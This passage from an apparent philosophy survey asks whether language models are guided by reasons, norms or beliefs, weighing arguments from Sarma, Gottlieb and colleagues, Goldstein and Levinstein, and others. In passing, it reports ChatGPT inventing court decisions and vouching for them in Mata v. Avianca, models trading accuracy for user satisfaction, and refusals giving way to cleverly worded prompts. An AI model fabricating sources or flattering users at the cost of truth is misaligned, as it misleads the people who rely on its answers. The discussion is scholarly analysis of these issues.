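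Keshet could accept all this and still say that the states mean nothing *to the model*. Some states of some models do mean something to the model if that requires them to guide what it does next. But if it requires the model to experience something, the argument is about consciousness, and a description of next-token prediction doesn't settle whether the model is conscious.

His conclusion about responsibility could also be correct even if the claim about reasons is false. Nobody blames Buckner's lioness for attacking a giraffe, although on Buckner's account she makes an inference and can make a bad one. Similarly, a language model might be guided by reasons in one of the less demanding senses while its developers and users bore all the responsibility.

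### Can a system trained on one score treat a norm as binding?

Sarma (2026), in *Agency and Architectural Limits*, sets aside consciousness and meaning and asks only how a system controls its behaviour. The argument runs as follows:

1. A system that norms govern must treat some acts as forbidden and not merely as costly. It must also be able to stop when it is about to commit one, whatever it would gain by going on.
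2. A system that maximises a single score can do neither, because every consideration enters the score as an amount, and a large enough amount of something else can outweigh it.
3. Language models that developers have trained on human preferences are systems of this kind.
4. Norms therefore cannot govern them.

Sarma illustrates the first premise with an aircraft whose instruments give contradictory readings in a storm. The autopilot keeps computing the best course from data that no longer make sense. A human pilot stops relying on the readings because carrying on is impermissible, not because stopping scores higher. Sarma thinks the alarm that prompts this has to work without inference. A faulty reasoner can't be trusted to infer that it is faulty, and a second reasoner that checked the first would need a third to check it. Some computers have a comparable device, a timer that restarts the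 machine when its main program hangs.

For the second premise, Sarma supposes that accuracy adds 100 points to a score. The system will then give up accuracy if doing so adds 101 points for user satisfaction. This assumes that satisfaction can add that many points. If it can never add more than 50, the system will not say something it is certain is false to satisfy the user. It may still risk a false statement when it is unsure. Suppose an answer would earn the full 50 points for satisfaction but has a 40% chance of losing the 100 points for accuracy. The expected loss is 40 points, so the system takes the risk, whereas at 60% it would not. People with firm principles do something similar. A driver who would not run anyone over for any sum of money still drives to the shops, despite the small risk of hitting someone.

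Sarma would answer that a boundary is still a weight if it holds only because of the size of the numbers. The same answer applies to ranking values in strict order, since the system must at some point stop pursuing the first value and turn to the second, and Sarma takes that point to reveal a rate of exchange between them. But then a true boundary and a very heavy weight may lead to the same behaviour in every case and differ only in mechanism.

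This makes the third premise crucial, and it is doubtful. Sarma's argument concerns systems in which maximising an objective determines every change of state and every output. That is a reasonable description of training, but a released model only runs the calculation that training produced. In the standard procedure, its parameters are fixed, no reward model scores its drafts, and nothing requires a search for the answer with the highest reward. Greedy decoding picks the token with the highest score, but that score represents a probability, not an amount of reward. In the earlier example of a blunt and a polite answer, the trained model wrote the blunt one 17% of the time. That was the best mix of answers given the penalty for drifting from the starting model, but a system that always picked the answer with more reward would never have been blunt. A model could still have learned to search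 internally for high-scoring answers, but whether it has depends on the trained network and can't be inferred from the training method.

Sarma's own defence of human agency supports the same conclusion. People also come from an optimising process, since natural selection favoured whatever left more offspring. Sarma replies that selection produced mechanisms that run by their own logic and do not calculate fitness, which is why people can override an impulse for the sake of a norm. If an optimising process can produce a creature that doesn't optimise, training might do the same. To rule this out, Sarma would need to show that gradient descent can't produce such a mechanism. It is not enough that gradient descent works on a single number, because natural selection can also be described as favouring a single quantity.

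Sarma also cites the models' failures. In the American court case *Mata v. Avianca*, lawyers filed a brief citing decisions that ChatGPT had invented, after it had assured them that the decisions were real. Sarma takes such errors as signs of a system that cannot stop when it lacks grounds for a claim. But people fail in this way too. Sarma says that an executive who crosses a moral line in pursuit of earnings had the capacity to stop and didn't use it, whereas a model that crosses a line had no such capacity. The behaviour is the same, and the verdicts differ only because of the premise about design, so the failures are not independent evidence for that premise. Sarma also holds that outside observation can show that the capacity is absent but never that it is present. If so, no good behaviour could count against the view, including that of models that usually decline when they can't answer.

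We can still draw the weaker conclusion that many trained refusals are likely to give way under pressure, as they do when a cleverly worded prompt gets round them, because preference training combines accuracy, tact and caution into a single score. Researchers could measure how firm a refusal is by finding an internal state that tracks violations, gradually raising the stakes, and checking whether that state still prevents the model from answering.

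### Persuasion when the parameters are fixed

Gottlieb and colleagues are not sure that language models think at all. Their claim is that if the models do think, they probably only associate one thought with another and never infer. The argument has two premises:

1. If only conditioning can directly change a move from one thought to another, and rational persuasion cannot, then the move is probably an association.
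2. Only conditioning can directly change a language model's moves from one thought to another.

Their example of an association is a person who eats lutefisk, a Scandinavian fish dish, and is then sick. From then on the smell makes him feel ill, even after he is told that someone had poisoned the fish. Extinction and counterconditioning can change such an association. In extinction, he smells the dish many times without being sick, and the link fades. In counterconditioning, a trainer attaches the opposite value to something, as when a shock collar teaches a dog that used to enjoy leaving the yard to stay inside it.

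Gottlieb and colleagues defend the second premise by going through the ways of changing a model's behaviour. Further pretraining looks like extinction. A model trained only on the sentence "colorless green ideas sleep furiously" will predict "furiously" after "sleep", but it will stop doing so after enough training on Wikipedia. Preference training looks like counterconditioning, as when raters mark down the reply "that's a stupid question" until the model no longer gives it. Changing the temperature also alters the output, but they exclude it because it doesn't target any particular transition between thoughts, just as they would exclude stimulating someone's brain with an electrode.

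Conversation is the difficult case, because telling a model that Baltimore is not in Texas seems to give it a reason to stop calling Baltimore the capital of Texas. A model that reads "1 gives 3, 2 gives 5, 3 gives 7" can also work out that 4 gives 9. Gottlieb and colleagues grant that this doesn't look much like associative learning, but they deny that it is rational persuasion. They argue that a person can act for a reason only if she believes it, and that beliefs are standing states, which a language model would have to store in its parameters. The parameters do not change during a conversation, so what a user says cannot become a belief and therefore cannot be the reason on which the model acts.

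Goldstein and Levinstein reject a similar argument, which they construct from Grace Helton's view that people have a belief only if they could revise it in the face of evidence. They distinguish beliefs that someone holds even when she isn't thinking about them from beliefs that are active at the moment. A model's parameters could store the lasting kind. The vectors it computes while processing the context, which change with every new sentence, could carry the active kind. A traveller who reads that her train leaves from platform 4 and walks there has acted on a belief, even if she has forgotten the number by evening.

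Othello-GPT is a clearer example of this. Its parameters contain a method for working out the board, but the board of the current game exists only in the vectors the model computes from the moves so far. If beliefs had to be in the parameters, the model could have no beliefs about the current game, even though its state for a single square determines which moves it predicts. Whether or not "belief" is the right word for that state, it represents the consideration and produces the output, which is most of what an operative reason has to do. A consideration in the context can therefore do that much without any change to the parameters.

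Gottlieb and colleagues also consider a less demanding idea, that conversation persuades a model by redirecting its attention. They answer that attention is open to rational criticism only when an inference controls it, so we would first have to know whether the model infers. That may be right, but it leaves the case of conversation undecided, and their second premise depends on deciding it in their favour. Unless it is, their argument rests only on the fact that training changes a model through many small adjustments. Such adjustments also trained the transformer that learned to follow chains of variables, and they produced a procedure that worked for combinations that were not in its training data.

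They are right about lasting change, however. Each new conversation starts from the same parameters, so the model may again say that Baltimore is in Texas. Developers can try to build reasons into the parameters by training on explanations, but in the experiment with the AI clerk, a small share of contrary examples largely reversed the effect. This looks more like conditioning than anything that happens within a conversation.

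### What the training objective leaves open

The redescription fallacy, as Millière and Buckner call it, is common in this debate. It is the argument that because pretraining teaches a model to predict tokens, the model does nothing else and therefore cannot reason. This argument ignores the later stages of training and confuses the objective that shaped a system with a full description of what the system does. Keshet comes close to the fallacy when he infers from the training objective that a model's competence involves no grasp of meaning. Gottlieb and colleagues deny committing it, and they seem to be right, because they allow that a model might have thoughts and ask only how it gets from one to the next.

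The failure of the argument from design doesn't show that reasons guide these systems. A sceptic can appeal to evidence from trained models instead, some of which Millière and Buckner supply. Models that solved advanced mathematics problems have still failed on altered versions of the old question about a kilogram of metal and a kilogram of feathers. Some models contain a circuit for syllogisms that works on any subject, but stored knowledge can override it when the conclusion is hard to believe. (People also accept invalid arguments more readily when they believe the conclusion.) Design does rule out some abilities. Computer scientists have proved that a transformer cannot solve certain problems with many dependent steps in a single pass, though it can solve them with a chain of thought. Nobody has a comparable proof that design rules out guidance by reasons.

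Grzankowski and colleagues ask why people call a model "just a next-token predictor" when they could equally say that it just multiplies numbers. They answer that training shaped the multiplication to predict tokens, so predicting tokens became its function. By the same reasoning, post-training makes a model more than a predictor. Unlike Play-Doh, WD-40 has kept its original function of driving water out of machine parts, although many people use it as a lubricant. As far as Grzankowski and colleagues can tell, its makers never reworked the basic formula for its other uses.

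They compare the next-token view with the idea in biology that natural selection acts only on genes. Inheritance works by copying genes, but an account that mentions only genes misses how they work together in an organism. Similarly, a model assembles a paragraph by choosing one token at a time, but that doesn't explain why the paragraph answers the question.

However, knowing what something is for doesn't show how it works. Suppose a newspaper prints many horoscopes, asks readers which ones helped them, and keeps only the favourites. After some years the column's function might well be to give advice, even though no step in producing it involves weighing a reader's reasons. Preference training could likewise give a model the function of pleasing raters without making it weigh reasons. Grzankowski and colleagues leave open whether models are sensitive to meaning at all. Their argument supports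 a standard by which a model's answer can be wrong, but showing that reasons produce the right answers requires evidence about the mechanism.

### Beliefs, desires and a weak kind of responsiveness

Davidson held that acting for a reason requires a belief and a desire. If he is right, language models can act for reasons only if they have both. Goldstein and Levinstein think there is strong evidence that models represent the world, because their internal states carry information about it, affect the output and acquired their role through training. They are much less sure that models have stable dispositions to act, which most theories of belief and desire also require.

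Some evidence suggests that reasons guide how these systems act. In one study that Goldstein and Levinstein cite, GPT-3 played a game in which one player proposes how to split a sum of money and the other accepts or rejects the offer. GPT-3 proposed more generous splits after it had played the player who accepts or rejects. Newer systems that write software break a task into parts, test the code and change the plan when something fails. We naturally describe such a system as wanting the program to work and believing that a certain change will fix it.

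Goldstein and Levinstein think instability may be the most serious objection. If a small change of wording leads to very different behaviour, it is hard to find one set of goals that explains all of it. They suggest that each conversation might produce a separate agent with its own goals, such as winning at chess in one and writing a good poem in another. This works well enough for different tasks, but it is much less attractive for the moral verdicts that flipped when "yes" and "no" changed places, because it would mean that swapping two words had created an agent with opposite values.

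They also suggest that a model has one stable goal, perhaps to please the user, and sometimes says things it doesn't believe. But a desire to please could explain almost any answer, so we would need a separate way to find out what the model believes. Existing methods are unreliable. Millière and Buckner report that when Levinstein and Herrmann tested probes that had learned to tell true statements from false ones, the probes did worse than chance on the negations of the same statements.

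Sekatskaya (2026), in *Against Coercion*, makes the bolder claim that current reasoning models already meet the condition of weak reasons-responsiveness and that some of them are emergent agents. Like Millière and Buckner, she separates the training objective from the mechanism that training produced to meet it. If she means the weak reaction to reasons that Fischer and Ravizza describe, a model only has to react to a reason in one possible situation. Many models would probably meet that condition, as Gemma did when it dropped a false step that researchers had planted in its arithmetic.

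This condition is very easy to meet. A navigation app meets it by taking another route when a road closes, because the closure is a sufficient reason to go a different way. The ticket buyer whose choices made no sense also meets it, which is why Fischer and Ravizza require more for responsibility. Sekatskaya's claim may well be true, but a system can meet the condition and still fail to respond to most of the reasons that matter.

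### Are people pattern-completers too?

All the arguments from design assume a contrast between what models do and what people do. Leibo, Vezhnevets and colleagues (2026) question this contrast in *A Theory of Appropriateness That Accounts for Norms of Rationality*. They propose that people follow norms by completing patterns, with something like a language model in their brains. On this account, a person in effect answers the question "What does a person such as I do in a situation such as this?" and then does it.

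In their example, Alice sees an apple and a banana. She remembers that she is hungry and likes apples, and the likely continuation is that she eats the apple. If she also remembers that her friend Bob asked her to save it for him, she probably eats the banana. A memory that apples are forbidden would have a stronger effect and would come up in many more situations. If she sees a plate instead of the banana, she doesn't need to be reminded that plates are inedible, because that knowledge is already in the network's weights.

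The theory relies on the difference between context and weights to explain how people follow norms. Norms that people can state, such as laws, operate through the context, while those they follow but can't put into words, such as how close to stand to a stranger, are in the weights. This would explain why people usually behave appropriately without thinking, even when distracted, and can still change course when someone mentions a rule. Leibo and colleagues treat calculation as a learned pattern too. People list the options, predict the consequences and choose the best where their culture considers it fitting to do so.

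If the theory is right, saying that a system "only completes patterns" can't show that it lacks guidance by reasons, unless people lack it too. Bob's request is a reason for Alice to leave the apple, and it changes what she does by entering her context. Gottlieb and colleagues say that nothing can become a language model's reason by entering its context.

But Leibo and colleagues assume, rather than demonstrate, that the brain contains a network like a language model. They defend the theory mainly as a simpler explanation of facts that other theories explain with rewards, and they say that pattern completion can account for everything those theories cover. That breadth is also a weakness, because whatever Alice had done, someone could have found a pattern that she was completing. Sarma makes the same complaint about theories that describe all behaviour as optimisation, because a vocabulary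 that fits every possible act can't be used to identify which mechanism produced it.

What people like Alice do can also differ from what she has reason to do. In a town where everyone else cheats a newcomer, one resident may see that it is unfair and refuse to join in. Leibo and colleagues could say that she is completing a different pattern, that of an honest person. They also hold that standards of justification are norms that a culture has developed. This is plausible for shaking hands or wearing black at a funeral, where the community's practice makes the act correct. It is much less plausible for decoding a cipher, because a wrongly decoded message would still be wrong if everyone decoded it the same way.
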